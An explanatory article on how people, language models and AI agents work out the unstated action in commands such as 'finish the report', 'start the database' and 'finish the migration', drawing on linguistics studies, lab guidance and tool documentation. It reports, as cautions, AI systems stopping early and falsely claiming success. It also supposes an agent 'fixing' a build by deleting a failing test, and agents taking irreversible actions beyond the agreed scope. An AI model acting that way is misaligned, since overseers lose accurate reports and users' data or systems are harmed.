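A preceding sentence helped most, which is encouraging because instructions usually come partway through a conversation. With that sentence added, NorBERT2 rose from 34% to 71%, higher than any NorLlama-3B result, although NorBERT2 has only 125 million parameters and NorLlama-3B has 24 times as many.

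The second study counted an answer as right only if it suited the context as well as the noun. This is still a loose test, because an interpreter can write or read an essay as well as translate it. The rise to 71% therefore means that NorBERT2 more often put a suitable accomplishment first, but not that it inferred Kim was translating.

Context could also mislead a model into choosing verbs that fit the subject but not the object. For "Kim began with the will" (the legal document), the top five verbs of another model, NorBERT3-base, were "write", "make", "take", "do" and "use", and the first two counted as right. When "the enemy" replaced Kim, the model kept "write" but moved "kill" and "steal" up the list. A document cannot be killed, and stealing one happens too quickly to be an accomplishment.

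GPT-3 made the opposite mistake with the publisher, where the object influenced its answer more than the subject did. The 2012 programs that multiplied a verb's scores for the two nouns had a crude safeguard against both errors, because a verb that didn't suit one of the nouns got a low combined score. A language model has no such rule built in. The blank may again have contributed to the error, though, because "What the enemy began to do was to kill" is a natural sentence if the reader forgets about the will.

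Radaelli and colleagues noticed that the weaker models gained most from context. They suggest that stronger models reach "encoding saturation", a point beyond which they can encode little more information about meaning. There is limited support for this in the figures, since NorBERT3-small was already one of the better models without context, and a preceding sentence still raised its score by more than 20 points. Weaker models also have more room to improve, which could by itself explain their larger gains.

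The scoring may also explain NorLlama-3B's decline. Without context, a model that relies on "make" almost always avoids losing a point. If a sentence about a French newspaper leads it to answer "send" instead, that answer is sensible in context but loses a point, because sending is instantaneous. Nobody has checked whether this happened.

The results don't favour either side in the older dispute about where the missing action comes from. Context changed the guesses, as a pragmatic account predicts, but the best model also did well without context, as it would if the nouns themselves carried information about events. Radaelli and colleagues draw the same mixed conclusion and add that a model with a proper lexical entry for "will" should not have produced "kill".

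### Coerced nouns inside BERT

Chen and Yavaş looked for coercion in the vectors that BERT computes for nouns. Unlike the fixed vectors of the 2012 programs, BERT's vectors change with the sentence, so "pizza" gets one vector in "I am eating a delicious pizza" and another in "I finished the pizza". If coercion makes "pizza" mean an activity in the second sentence, its vector might move towards those of words like "meeting" and "picnic".

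To test this, they linked each noun in their collection of sentences to the ten most similar occurrences of other nouns, and counted how many of these neighbours had the same type. In ordinary sentences, 63% did. In coerced sentences, 50% did, but only 17% of the neighbours had the type that the context required. A version of BERT with extra training on word senses showed a similar drop, from 81% in ordinary sentences to 65% in coerced ones.

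The noun therefore mostly kept its own type, which fits Asher's account and that of Godard and Jayez better than Pustejovsky's original one. Chen and Yavaş treat this as only a first indication, and there are reasons for caution. BERT starts from the word itself when it builds a vector, so "pizza" would probably stay near other foods under any theory. The vectors also reflect subject matter. Only 9% of the neighbours of "student" were people, and most were classrooms and schools. The coerced sentences were also of several kinds, and some, such as the one about the roaring stadium, had no missing action.

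The method may be more useful for the trigger problem. Chen and Yavaş repeated the analysis with the noun hidden, so the vector depended only on the surrounding words. They then compared how much the neighbours' types varied in three kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | Noun visible | Noun hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("I am eating a delicious pizza") | little variety | little variety |
| Coerced ("I finished the pizza") | more variety | little variety |
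| Open to almost any noun ("Perhaps you just need a linguist") | more variety | more variety |

A program might use the pattern to notice that a noun and its context don't match. However, the pattern appears in averages, and Chen and Yavaş did not test whether it identifies individual sentences. Even if it does, the program would know only that "finish" calls for some activity, not which one.

### Invented containers

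The nouns in these tests are nearly always familiar ones. A phrase like "finish the pizza" may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model could get the right answer from memory. Claire Bonial and colleagues avoided this by inventing words in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, which they classed as a frontier model.

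Bonial and colleagues used ordinary metonymies such as "sip the bottle", which they call coercion. Here the verb gives the action, and the container stands for its contents.

Each of the study's 60 items contained two short texts. In the first text of one item, Jim rinses a "glempkit", puts it on the stove, corks it, lifts it by the rim and then sips it. In the second, he blends a "tropmir" with milk, squirts it from a bottle, dissolves it, spreads it on dough and then chips it. The descriptions suggest that a glempkit is a container and a tropmir is a substance. People readily use a container's name for its contents but not the reverse, so sipping the glempkit should seem more natural than chipping the tropmir. Two human judges chose the container-for-contents text 94% of the time.

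| Model | Familiar words | Invented words | Method |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% | choice |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% | choice |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% | choice |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 85% | surprisal |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82% | 49% | choice |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 80% | 65% | surprisal |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 53% | choice |

Bonial and colleagues conclude that larger models can extend coercion to new words. The results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B support this, since neither model can have memorised anything about glempkits. The test had only 60 items, so the scores between 49% and 60% are hard to distinguish from guessing.

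The effect of model size is less clear because the method also varied. Five of the models had to choose between the options, while for the other two, Bonial and colleagues treated the text with the lower surprisal as the model's preference. Both models scored by surprisal did well for their size, and the small Llama base model outperformed GPT-4o-mini. Neither method tested what the models took "sipped the glempkit" to mean. A model could prefer that phrase without working out that Jim drank the contents, because people are more likely to sip something after lifting it by the rim than to chip something after spreading it on dough.

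Another of their experiments may matter more for missing actions. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat", and in earlier research they partly extended this restriction to invented words like "asneld". The models also avoided "the asleep cat", but none extended the restriction to invented words as people had. GPT-5.4 put words like "asneld" before the noun 75% of the time, compared with 65% for other invented adjectives, even though it could identify which words belonged to the "asleep" group when asked.

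Speakers seem to learn some limits on logical metonymy partly from what they never hear. For example, "Kim began the tunnel" can't mean that Kim began travelling through it. A model that learns less from what is absent might accept unstated actions (covert events) that a speaker would exclude, but Bonial and colleagues didn't test covert events.

### No published test of the strongest models

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well the leading models of 2025 and 2026 recover a missing action. Chen and Yavaş's May 2026 review of earlier work lists only studies of older or smaller models, and the GPT-5.4 results concern containers rather than missing actions.

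The Norwegian scores don't show how well current assistants would do. Those models had at most 7 billion parameters and had to continue a text with a single word, while a current assistant can reason about a request and look at the file in question. A low score on a fill-in-the-blank test of this kind might reflect only the wording of the blank, or a high score only a tendency to answer "make". GPT-3's score rose from 37% to 69% after a change of examples, which also shows how much a result can depend on the way the question is put. Good performance on other tasks doesn't establish that current models have solved the problem either.

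The closest recent evidence concerns a related inference, whether an event in progress reached its end. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested state-of-the-art open-weight models on this, much as Pruś and colleagues had asked people about boiling an egg. The models tended to assume that accomplishments, such as building a house, had been completed.

People were divided about such cases too, so readers may make some of the same errors. The errors could still matter in an office. An assistant that reads "Priya was writing the summary last week" and assumes the summary is complete might respond to "finish the report" by formatting a document that still lacks its summary.

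## "Finish the report" as an instruction to an AI assistant, 2025 to 2026

An assistant that opened the file would see that the summary was missing. In 2026, an AI assistant can usually read the document and the earlier conversation, and use some tools, before it acts. This can help it work out what "finish the report" leaves unstated, as long as it looks for the right thing.

### An activity that somebody already began

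Someone who says "finish" assumes that something is already under way. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and they usually test for one by checking whether it survives negation and questions. "Nadia didn't finish the report" and "Did Nadia finish the report?" both suggest that Nadia had started, but "Nadia didn't write the report" does not.

The word "finish" means the assistant only has to consider what somebody began doing with the report and left incomplete, rather than everything people do with reports. If nobody has started translating a report, "finish the report" is an unlikely way to ask for a translation.

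Activities can be part of larger ones. Drafting section four is part of writing the report, which is part of a job that may run from the first outline to emailing the file. A user who says "finish" may mean the smaller activity that was interrupted or everything that remains of the larger job. Sending the report can be the last step of that job, so "finish" may include it even though Spalek and Sæbø's analysis excludes "finish sending the report".

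The assistant also has to work out whose work it is being asked to finish. In the derivation from Pustejovsky's rule, "you" does both the writing and the finishing, but in practice one person can finish what another began. Franz Xaver Süssmayr finished Mozart's Requiem, and an assistant can finish a report of which the user wrote the first half. The interrupted work may also be the assistant's own, such as a draft that stopped when the user closed the window, or it may belong to a colleague who is still working on it. If Omar is writing section five this afternoon, the assistant should leave that section alone even though it is empty.

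Sometimes the assistant finds no report. The user may want one written from scratch, since "finish" can cover a whole job. But a user who says "finish" is more likely than one who says "write" to have a half-written report, so the assistant may be looking in the wrong folder.

### Evidence for each reading

The table lists six readings of the command, with examples of what would support each.

| Reading | What is already under way | Evidence for it |
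|---|---|---|
| Draft the rest | writing | empty headings, a sentence that breaks off, notes for a section that doesn't exist |
| Revise | rewriting | tracked changes up to page nine and none after it |
| Check | comparing the text with its sources | corrected figures in the first three tables only |
| Format | laying out the pages | the house style on the early pages only |
| Read | reading | an earlier request to summarise the first half |
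| Submit | the whole job, nearly done | an approved version and an unsent email to the client |

The state of the document is usually the best evidence of what "finish the report" means, because most interrupted work leaves a boundary in the file between the pages somebody has worked on and the pages nobody has touched. Reading is the exception because it leaves the text unchanged, as Godard and Jayez conceded. Only the conversation can show that a reader got as far as page twelve.

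A file can also contain several boundaries, as when a report lacks a conclusion, has unanswered comments in its second half and uses two different fonts. The assistant then has to use the conversation to choose among them, much as readers used the earlier text in the experiments on context. The last activity that the user and the assistant discussed is a strong candidate.

The assistant's tools are more useful for ruling out readings than for choosing one. An assistant without email access can't submit the report, but having access doesn't show that the user wants it submitted, since they may have connected the account months ago for another purpose. A read-only connection to the file doesn't rule out drafting, because the assistant can write the missing section in its reply.

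Knowing who the user is helps to interpret "finish the report" mainly when it shows what they were doing with the report. A request from the report's author suggests that the writing or revising is unfinished, while a request from a reviewer suggests that the review is unfinished. These inferences can be wrong because people also delegate work outside their own role. For example, a reviewer who has just listed ten faults may want the assistant to correct them, which is the author's job.

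### The assistant as the unspoken subject

The following is an inference that no published experiment appears to have tested. People and programs both use the subject of a sentence to guess the missing action. When someone tells an AI assistant to finish a report, the unspoken subject is the assistant, and assistants have mostly been used to produce text and described as doing so. A model that draws on this association will lean towards writing rather than reviewing.

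Older programs already tended to choose "write", probably because of their training texts. If the assistant's role also makes "write" more likely, the two influences could add up.

The argument is open to doubt because the agents of 2026 also run tests, compare files and check figures, so writing may no longer be so typical of them. A model may also interpret a request without taking its own nature into account. An experimenter could test the argument by giving the same model the same folder and varying only who is to do the work, for example "Finish the report" against "Tell the auditor what to do to finish the report". If the first version produced more new paragraphs in reports that were already complete, the argument would gain support.

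Even a strong tendency of this kind matters less if the assistant looks at the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users who say "finish the report" want writing, 30% want checking and 10% want formatting. The assistant opens the file and finds every section written, with corrections to the figures in the first half only. Suppose such a file turns up in 1 in 20 cases where the user wants writing, 1 in 2 where the user wants checking and 1 in 4 where the user wants formatting. Multiplying each percentage by the matching rate gives 0.03, 0.15 and 0.025. Dividing each result by their total gives a 15% chance that the user wants writing, 73% for checking and 12% for formatting. An assistant that relied on the original 60% and started writing without opening the file would probably have done the wrong task.

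### The same words with two right answers

Lena, an analyst, asks her assistant in the morning to draft a quarterly report from a folder of spreadsheets, one section at a time. By noon it has written the first three sections, and the headings "Regional sales" and "Outlook" have nothing under them. After lunch she types "finish the report". The interrupted activity is drafting, which the assistant was doing, and the text in the file ends where the drafting stopped in the conversation. The assistant should write the two missing sections and not rework the first three, which Lena has read and accepted.

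A week later the report is complete, and Marcus, who runs the finance department, opens it with the same assistant. He asks whether the figures in the first table match the spreadsheets, then asks the same about the second and third. The assistant corrects errors in two of the tables. After a phone call, Marcus types "finish the report". The assistant should check the remaining four tables.

In the second case, an assistant that tends to read "finish" as "finish writing" could mistake the lack of a conclusion for unfinished work, since the report ends with a table. Lena's company never puts conclusions in its quarterly reports, as last quarter's report in the same folder shows. An assistant that wrote one would add unapproved text to an approved document and leave the four tables unchecked.

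Small changes to either case would change the answer. If Lena had mentioned at noon that Omar was handling "Outlook", the assistant should write only "Regional sales". If Marcus had said before his phone call that the remaining tables came straight from the auditors, he might well have meant finishing the page layout.

### When the report counts as finished

The choice of action also determines when the assistant should stop. Drafting ends when every planned section is written, and checking ends after the last figure. Revising has no natural end, since another pass can nearly always improve a report a little, so somebody has to set a limit, such as resolving the reviewer's last comment. If the user meant the larger job, it may end only with something outside the document, such as a manager's approval.

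An assistant often has to judge from descriptions how much of the work is done. A project note might read "Omar was updating the cost tables on Friday", which doesn't show whether he finished. The example of boiling an egg left the same question open, and linguists call this the imperfective paradox. It affects accomplishments but not activities such as running, which have no set end, so "the athletes were running" implies that they ran.

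Ma and Miyao tested whether language models distinguish the two kinds of verb. They put 100 verbs of each kind in two sentences, one with an interruption and one without, for 400 items in total. They asked each model to label the simple past ("built", "ran") as true, false or unknown, acting as a strict logician and not relying on common sense. The table gives the range of scores for seven open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

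| Description | Right answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---:|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo | unknown | 0–47% |
| The same, but a storm destroyed the frame | false | 3–47% |
| The athletes were running on the track | true | 97–100% |
| The same, but it started to hail | true | 85–98% |

The high scores for running mean little, because a model that always answered "true" would get 100% on both of those rows. Six of the seven models nearly did this when nothing interrupted the event, judging at least 94% of the accomplishments complete. Qwen2.5 judged only 53% complete.

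The uninterrupted cases are weaker evidence of a fault in the models, because people disagreed about similar sentences when Pruś and colleagues asked them, and Ma and Miyao scored the models against the textbook answer rather than human judgements. The storm case is stronger evidence, because the models wrongly answered "true" for 46% to 75% of the accomplishments even though the text stated the interruption. Some of their other wrong answers were apparently "unknown", which is a milder mistake.

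"Write", as in "write a report", is a verb of creation, a group that the models found difficult. When something interrupted the event, the models were right on average 18% of the time for verbs of creation, such as "build", and 46% for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross". The test included only eight motion verbs, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Ma and Miyao suggest that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built" but that an expectation of success overrides it. Their evidence that the models encode this difference is thin, because they measured the encoding in BERT, which was not one of the seven models.

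Changing the instructions fixed some errors but introduced others. For one Llama model, accuracy on the uninterrupted accomplishments was 2% at first, 36% with a definition of the two kinds of event, 67% with step-by-step reasoning, and 97% when the model first had to imagine three ways the event could have been interrupted. But with that last instruction, its accuracy on uninterrupted activities fell from 98% to zero, so it no longer inferred that athletes who were running had run. An assistant with the same fault would treat every note about past work as unreliable and redo all of that work.

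Larger versions of Qwen2.5 did much better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged every uninterrupted accomplishment complete, while the 32-billion model correctly answered "unknown" for 91%. The 72-billion model did about as well overall as the 32-billion one. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that the leading assistants of late 2026, which are far more capable, make the mistake much less often.

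More context can help too, though not every model benefits. Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, asked six models similar questions with and without the short story each came from, such as whether a boy who "was sleeping well" had "slept well". They scored each type of answer from 0 to 1, combining how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how many of the cases where that answer was correct it found. With the story, GPT-4o's score for "true" rose from 0.37 to 0.69, and for "false" from 0.50 to 0.64. A small Llama model's score for "true" fell from 0.48 to 0.23. No model scored above 0.15 for "unsure", which is the right answer about Omar's tables until somebody opens the file. The test is only loosely comparable to "finish the report", since sleeping has no built-in end, and GPT-4o is now old.

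Opening the file shows the assistant whether Omar's tables are up to date, but this check doesn't work for tasks that leave no trace, including some of the assistant's own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a coding model from November 2025 that uses compaction, which condenses its record of a long task so that it can continue. If the condensed record reads "was checking the figures in section three", an assistant that takes this to mean "checked" will skip the rest of the section.

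Assistants can also stop early and report success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems doing this when they clearly haven't finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one person's experience, not a measurement, and the cause may have nothing to do with language. But the instruction "finish the report" makes a false claim of success hard to catch. If Marcus reads "I've finished the report", he will take it to mean that the tables are right, while the assistant may only have added a conclusion. "I checked tables four to seven and corrected one total" leaves much less room for that misunderstanding.

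### The laboratories' guidance on reading requests

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's intentions for its models. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It classes this as pursuing the wrong goal, and lists execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but does it badly, as a separate risk. For "finish the report", writing a conclusion that Marcus didn't want is pursuing the wrong goal, and missing a wrong total in table five is an execution error.

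The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it groups both kinds of failure as originating with the model, but would have kept them apart. "Finish the report" is a good argument for separating them, because more careful checking would not have helped an assistant that was writing a conclusion.

The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the models should understand what people intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the document also warns against the opposite fault, where a model "privately decides" what someone really wants. An assistant would be reading Lena too literally if it added a closing sentence to her report and left two sections empty,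 and too freely if it rewrote her cautious forecast because a bolder one would impress the board.

For ambiguous requests between these extremes, the guidance, as thezvi summarizes it, is to cover every reading where possible. The assistant could check Marcus's four tables and also mention that the report has no conclusion, which adds one sentence for him to read. But it can't both send the report and hold it back. For that case, OpenAI's release notes for September 2025 describe two principles. An agent should act only within the scope that it and the user have agreed on, explicitly or implicitly, and it should prefer reversible steps. Leaving a drafted email in the outbox is reversible, unlike sending it. thezvi notes that users have been able to override the rule on side effects since October, so Lena could give a standing instruction to send each report once it is complete.

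Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may take into account that the person asked for predictable hours in an earlier conversation, provided it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. Similarly, an assistant that remembers Lena's dislike of long reports could keep "Outlook" to half a page and say why.

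A vague instruction doesn't give the model unlimited freedom either. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family and has to admit that it failed. Similarly, an assistant told to "finish" a report may find that the data for one section never arrived. The instruction puts pressure on the assistant to fill the section, but invented sales figures would leave the report less finished than a note listing the missing numbers.

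Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, with a crucial role in training. thezvi writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. If that is right, Claude's reading of "finish the report" should depend less on a rule for ambiguous requests and more on what a conscientious colleague would do. Such a colleague would find where the work stopped, continue from there without redoing Lena's accepted sections, and acknowledge anything left undone. Both approaches lead to the same actions in the two scenarios.

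Neither company's guidance guarantees the behaviour it describes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version. The blogger thezvi complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The examples that thezvi, Infobae and Clubic describe also don't test logical metonymy. In them, the user asks the model to compare job offers, order food, write to colleagues or get a fee cancelled. Each request names what the user wants done, and the difficulty is in deciding how far to go or what information to use. A model trained on such examples could learn a good deal about tact and limits without learning to work out whether "finish" means write or check.

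## "Start the database" and other commands about software and data, 2025 to 2026

An agent told to "start the database" can often learn more by inspecting the object than one told to "finish the report". One command shows whether a database server is running, whereas a report looks the same whether or not anyone has read it. But the wording is harder to interpret, because "start the database" may not leave out an action at all, and software nouns such as "migration" and "build" name both things and events. No published study appears to have tested how people or agents interpret these commands, so the readings here are inferences from theories of coercion and from how the tools work.

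### Running a database and making one

On the causative reading of "start the database", the user wants the database server, the program that answers requests for the data, to be running, and the instruction leaves out no action. On the aspectual readings, the user wants the agent to begin some work on the database, such as designing its tables, but doesn't specify the work, so the agent has to choose it.

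Even the causative reading requires a small inference. Strictly speaking, a database is a collection of data, and data can't run. The manual page for *pg_ctl*, a tool that controls PostgreSQL database servers, describes the "start" command as launching a server, and one server can manage several databases. "Database" therefore stands for the server that manages it, an ordinary metonymy like "Henderson" for Henderson's tax return. If a user says "start the orders database" and the same server also holds the payroll, launching the server makes both available.

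Adding one word to "start the database" can make clear which reading is meant. "Start up the database" can only mean running it, and "start on the database" can only mean beginning some work on it, since nobody says "start on the engine" to mean "turn the engine on". But "start on the database" still leaves the kind of work unspecified.

Without such a word, the conversation often makes one reading much more likely. If a developer has just complained that an application can't connect to its database, "start the database" almost certainly means launching the server. If the developer has been discussing which customer details a new product should store, it more likely means designing or creating the tables.

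### What "start" does in software tools

The commands called "start" in common tools are all causative. *systemctl(1)*, the manual page for the command that controls systemd, the service manager on many Linux computers, describes "start" as activating a unit, such as a database service. Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, has a "start" command that restarts stopped containers and never creates new ones. AWS's *Starting an Amazon RDS DB instance that was previously stopped* describes the same operation for a database that Amazon manages for the customer.

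| Tool | What "start" does | Command or step for making a new one |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | launches a server for existing data | "init" |
| systemd | activates a service | installing the service first |
| Docker Compose | restarts existing containers | "up" |
| Amazon RDS | starts a stopped database instance | creating an instance |

In all four, "start" applies to something that already exists and isn't running. This is good evidence of how database administrators use the word, so the causative reading is a reasonable first guess when an administrator is speaking. It is weaker evidence about other users, because someone talking to an agent can say "start" without having thought about how it differs from "init", a choice they would have to make when typing a command into PostgreSQL's tool.

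Docker's documentation uses "start" more loosely in its explanations than in its commands. It recommends the "up" command to "start or restart" all the services in a project, although "up" also creates containers. An agent that chose Docker's "start" command only because the user had said "start" would fail on a new computer with no containers yet.

Using "up" every time carries a different risk. If a service's configuration has changed since Docker created its container, Docker stops the old container and makes a new one. It preserves mounted volumes, which are storage areas outside the container, but a database that kept its files inside the old container would lose them. An agent asked to get the database running would then have replaced it with an empty one.

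Starting a managed database can also have side effects. AWS charges for at least ten minutes each time a customer starts an instance. T-Systems' *Starting an Instance* describes a cloud service where starting a stopped database triggers a full backup, and starting a primary database also starts any read replicas (read-only copies). These effects are minor, but an agent can't completely undo them by stopping the database again.

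### What the system can show

Before an agent decides whether to run the database or work on it, it can check whether a server is installed and running, whether the database has tables, and whether the tables hold any records. The following table gives the most likely reading for each result, assuming that nothing in the conversation suggests a different one.

| What the agent finds | Likeliest meaning of "start the database" |
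|---|---|
| A stopped server with existing data | launch the server |
| An installed server but no data directory | create an empty database and launch the server |
| A running server, and a database with no tables | design or create the tables |
| Tables with no records in them | load the first records |
| Empty tables and an older database with the same kind of data | move the data across |
| A running server with tables and records | probably none of these |

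PostgreSQL's "status" command distinguishes between the first two rows fairly well through its exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. The code is 3 if the server isn't running and 4 if nobody has specified an accessible data directory, the folder that holds the databases.

A code of 4 can appear even when a database exists, because the folder may be somewhere else or the agent may lack permission to open it. An agent that responded by creating a database could leave the user with two, one of them empty, and an application connected to the wrong one. Similarly, systemd's "status" command shows "not-found" when it has no unit file for a service, but the database could be outside systemd, in a Docker container or on a managed service.

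The agent normally needs a running server to look for tables, create them, load records or move data. Launching the server is therefore a useful first step on every reading of "start the database" except designing the tables on paper. An agent that launches a stopped server and then looks inside has often done what the user wanted, and if not, it has made little of the later work harder. The main exception is a server that somebody stopped on purpose. AWS mentions saving money as a reason to stop an instance, and an administrator may also have stopped a server to repair its files.

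The last row of the table is the most puzzling for an agent, because a user who wants a server started normally believes it isn't running. The user may be wrong, perhaps because the application is trying to reach the database at an old address, making it seem down. Or the user may mean a different database, possibly one that doesn't exist yet.

Restarting a running PostgreSQL server stops it first, which by default disconnects everyone using it and cancels any changes still in progress. A restart could cover the first possibility, because systemd's "restart" command also starts services that aren't running, but it wouldn't fix a wrong address.

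The agent must also tell a slow start from a failed one. PostgreSQL's tool waits 60 seconds by default for the server to accept connections. If the server takes longer, the tool returns an error code, even though the server may still start later. On Amazon RDS, starting an instance can take minutes to hours. systemd reports a separate state, "activating", for a service that is still starting. An agent that mistakes a slow start for a missing database might create a second database while the first is still starting.

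None of these checks shows what the user intended. Suppose a company's old sales database is full of records and its server is stopped. A developer planning a new product says "start the database". The state of the old server suggests launching it, but the developer may mean a database that doesn't exist yet. The checks are most useful once the agent knows which database the user means.

### "Finish the migration"

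"Migration" can mean moving data from one system to another, but programmers also use the word for a change to a database's structure, such as adding a column. In Django, a framework for building websites, such a migration is a file, and Django's *Migrations* describes separate commands for writing it ("makemigrations") and applying it to a database ("migrate"). In Ruby on Rails, another web framework, a generator creates the file and the developer runs it later, as *Active Record Migrations* describes.

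"Migration" is a dual noun that combines a thing and an event, much as Pustejovsky's complex types combine a book's physical object and its content. If "migration" in "finish the migration" means the event, the command is complete, and the agent should finish migrating the database. If it means the file, the command leaves out an action, most obviously writing. An agent can't decide whether there is a covert event until it has decided what "migration" names, so it has to solve the trigger problem and the source problem together.

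A developer who asks an agent to finish a migration may have stopped at any of several points:

- **The file is incomplete.** A new Rails migration may contain only an empty method, and Django can create a file with an empty list of operations for the developer to fill in. The agent should probably write the rest.
- **The file is complete, but nobody has applied it.** Django's "showmigrations" command lists each migration and its status. The developer may want the agent to run the migration, or may only want a last check of the file.
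- **Somebody has applied it to a test database.** Django's documentation advises developers to run the same migration on their colleagues' computers, on a rehearsal system and eventually on the live system. "Finish" could mean any of the remaining steps. It could also mean saving the file in the project's version history, which the documentation recommends once the migration has worked.
- **It failed partway through.** With PostgreSQL, Django normally applies a migration as a single transaction, so a failure leaves the structure as it was. MySQL, another database system, has no such protection for structural changes, and somebody has to undo the completed part by hand before trying again.

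The third case is the most dangerous for an agent that relies on system state. The migration hasn't been applied to the live database, but the developer may be waiting for a colleague's approval or for a quiet hour of the night, and the list of applied migrations doesn't show either reason.

Running a migration by mistake is also harder to correct than writing one. If the agent adds unwanted lines to a file, the developer can delete them. If it applies the migration, Django can sometimes reverse the change, but it stops with an error if an operation has no reverse. Its documentation gives the example of a command that deletes a table. Even a successful reversal may not restore everything. Reversing a migration that created a table also deletes any records added since, and reversing the deletion of a column can restore the column without its contents.

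"Continue the migration" raises a further problem when the migration changes records and not just structure. An example in Django's documentation fills in each person's full name from their first and last names. If this migration stops halfway, the agent can safely rerun it from the beginning, because combining the same two names again gives the same result. But if a migration that raises every price by 10% stops halfway, rerunning it would raise the first half of the prices by 21% in total, so the agent has to find the record where the earlier run stopped.

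### "Start the build" and "fix the build"

Makers of build tools define "build" in different ways. The *Glossary* for Jenkins, a widely used automation tool, defines a build as the result of running a job once. Atlassian's *build*, a glossary entry for the competing tool Bamboo, defines it as the execution itself. Google Cloud's *Package cloud_build (3.2.1)* defines it as a description of where the source code is, how to turn it into a program and where to store the output.

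The meaning of "build" shifts even within the Jenkins glossary, which defines a build as a result but describes an aborted build as one "interrupted before it reaches its expected end". A result can't be interrupted, so "build" must mean the process there. Programmers seem to understand both senses without difficulty, just as people understand that a breakfast can be both long and delicious.

In "Start the build", "the build" usually refers to a process, which the agent should run. If the project has no build configuration yet, the phrase may instead mean "start writing the build configuration", with the action of writing left unstated. An agent can distinguish these cases by checking whether a configuration exists.

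The word "build" can also hide what a job will do. According to a request in Jenkins's issue tracker, the tool tends to call everything a build, though a plugin lets users rename the "build now" button to "deploy now". Deploying means putting a program into use. If a team's deployment job is also called a "build", an agent that interprets "start" correctly could still start the wrong job and release unfinished software to customers.

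"Fix the build" is not a logical metonymy, because "fix" names an action, if only loosely. But the agent still needs to know what "build" means. If run 412 has failed, nothing can change its result, and the user wants the next run to succeed. The agent might have to correct the program, a test or the build configuration. Jenkins distinguishes a failed build, which had a fatal error, from an unstable one, which had less serious problems such as a failed test. An agent that treated the build only as a result on a status page could "fix" an unstable one by deleting the failing test, which would make the page look right but leave the program broken.

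### Eight common objects

The table adds five objects to the three already discussed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other programmers review before somebody merges it. A pipeline is a series of automated steps, such as building, testing and releasing a program.

| Object | Start | Continue | Finish | What settles it | Can a wrong choice be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
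| Database | launch the server; begin designing, creating or filling it | go on designing or loading | complete the tables or the loading | server status, tables, record counts | a launch, mostly; mixed-up records, only with a backup |
| Server | run it; begin setting it up | go on setting it up | complete the setup | whether it is installed and running | usually, by stopping it or restoring its settings |
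| Migration | write the file; run it | go on writing; resume the run | write the rest; apply it to the remaining databases | the file, the list of applied migrations | a file, yes; a run, only sometimes |
| Build | run it; write its configuration | resume a paused run; go on writing | complete the run or the configuration | the configuration, the last run | a run, yes, unless it released something |
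| Pull request | open it; begin reviewing it | add changes; go on reviewing | complete the code; complete the review; merge it | its author, open comments, approvals | edits, yes; a merge, with a further change |
| Pipeline | run it; write its steps | resume at the stopped step; go on writing | run or write the remaining steps | the definition, the last run | depends on what the steps did |
| Dataset | begin collecting, labelling or cleaning it | do the same for more records | do the same for all records | missing labels, notes, the original file | yes, if the original survives |
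| Backup | run it; set up a schedule | resume the copying | complete the copy or the schedule | the log, the schedule | an extra copy, yes; an overwritten one, no |

For several of the objects, whether a mistake can be undone depends more on whether the system writes the object or runs it than on the object itself. Migration files, build configurations and pipeline definitions are text, and most teams keep earlier versions of them. Running one changes something outside the file, and restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse that change. When a noun can mean either the file or the event of running it, the event sense therefore tends to be riskier.

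"Finish the pull request" can refer to an especially wide range of actions. A programmer who wrote the change may want the agent to complete the code, while a reviewer may want it to check the remaining files. Either could also mean merging the change, which affects everyone who uses the shared code. Unanswered comments suggest that merging would be premature. Two approvals and no open comments make it more likely that the user means merging, but many teams want a person to do the merge.

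The dataset row is closest to "finish the report". If the first 4,000 of 10,000 records in a file have labels, the agent can see where the labeling stopped and label the rest. Cleaning often leaves no visible stopping point. If somebody has been removing duplicates, an agent can't tell from the remaining records whether the job is half done or complete.

### Ambiguous requests in PrepBench

Much of the work on a dataset is combining tables, removing duplicates and making the format of dates and names consistent. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 306 such tasks, taken from a series of practice exercises for data analysts. The models had to write code that produced the expected tables.

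The original requests were often ambiguous. In an example about conference registrations, the user doesn't mention that some people appear twice. The agent could keep either each person's latest record or the one with the highest fee, and both choices would produce a tidy table. Xu and colleagues wrote a clarified version of each request and also let the models question a simulated user about the original. The figures below are for GPT-5.1-Codex, which did best.

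| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Original request, no questions | about 29% |
| Original request, with questions | 54.9% |
| Clarified request | 85.3% |

The clarified requests raised all ten models' scores by 27 to 56 percentage points, and questions raised them by 4 to 28. The models are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that vague wording was a major cause of failure.

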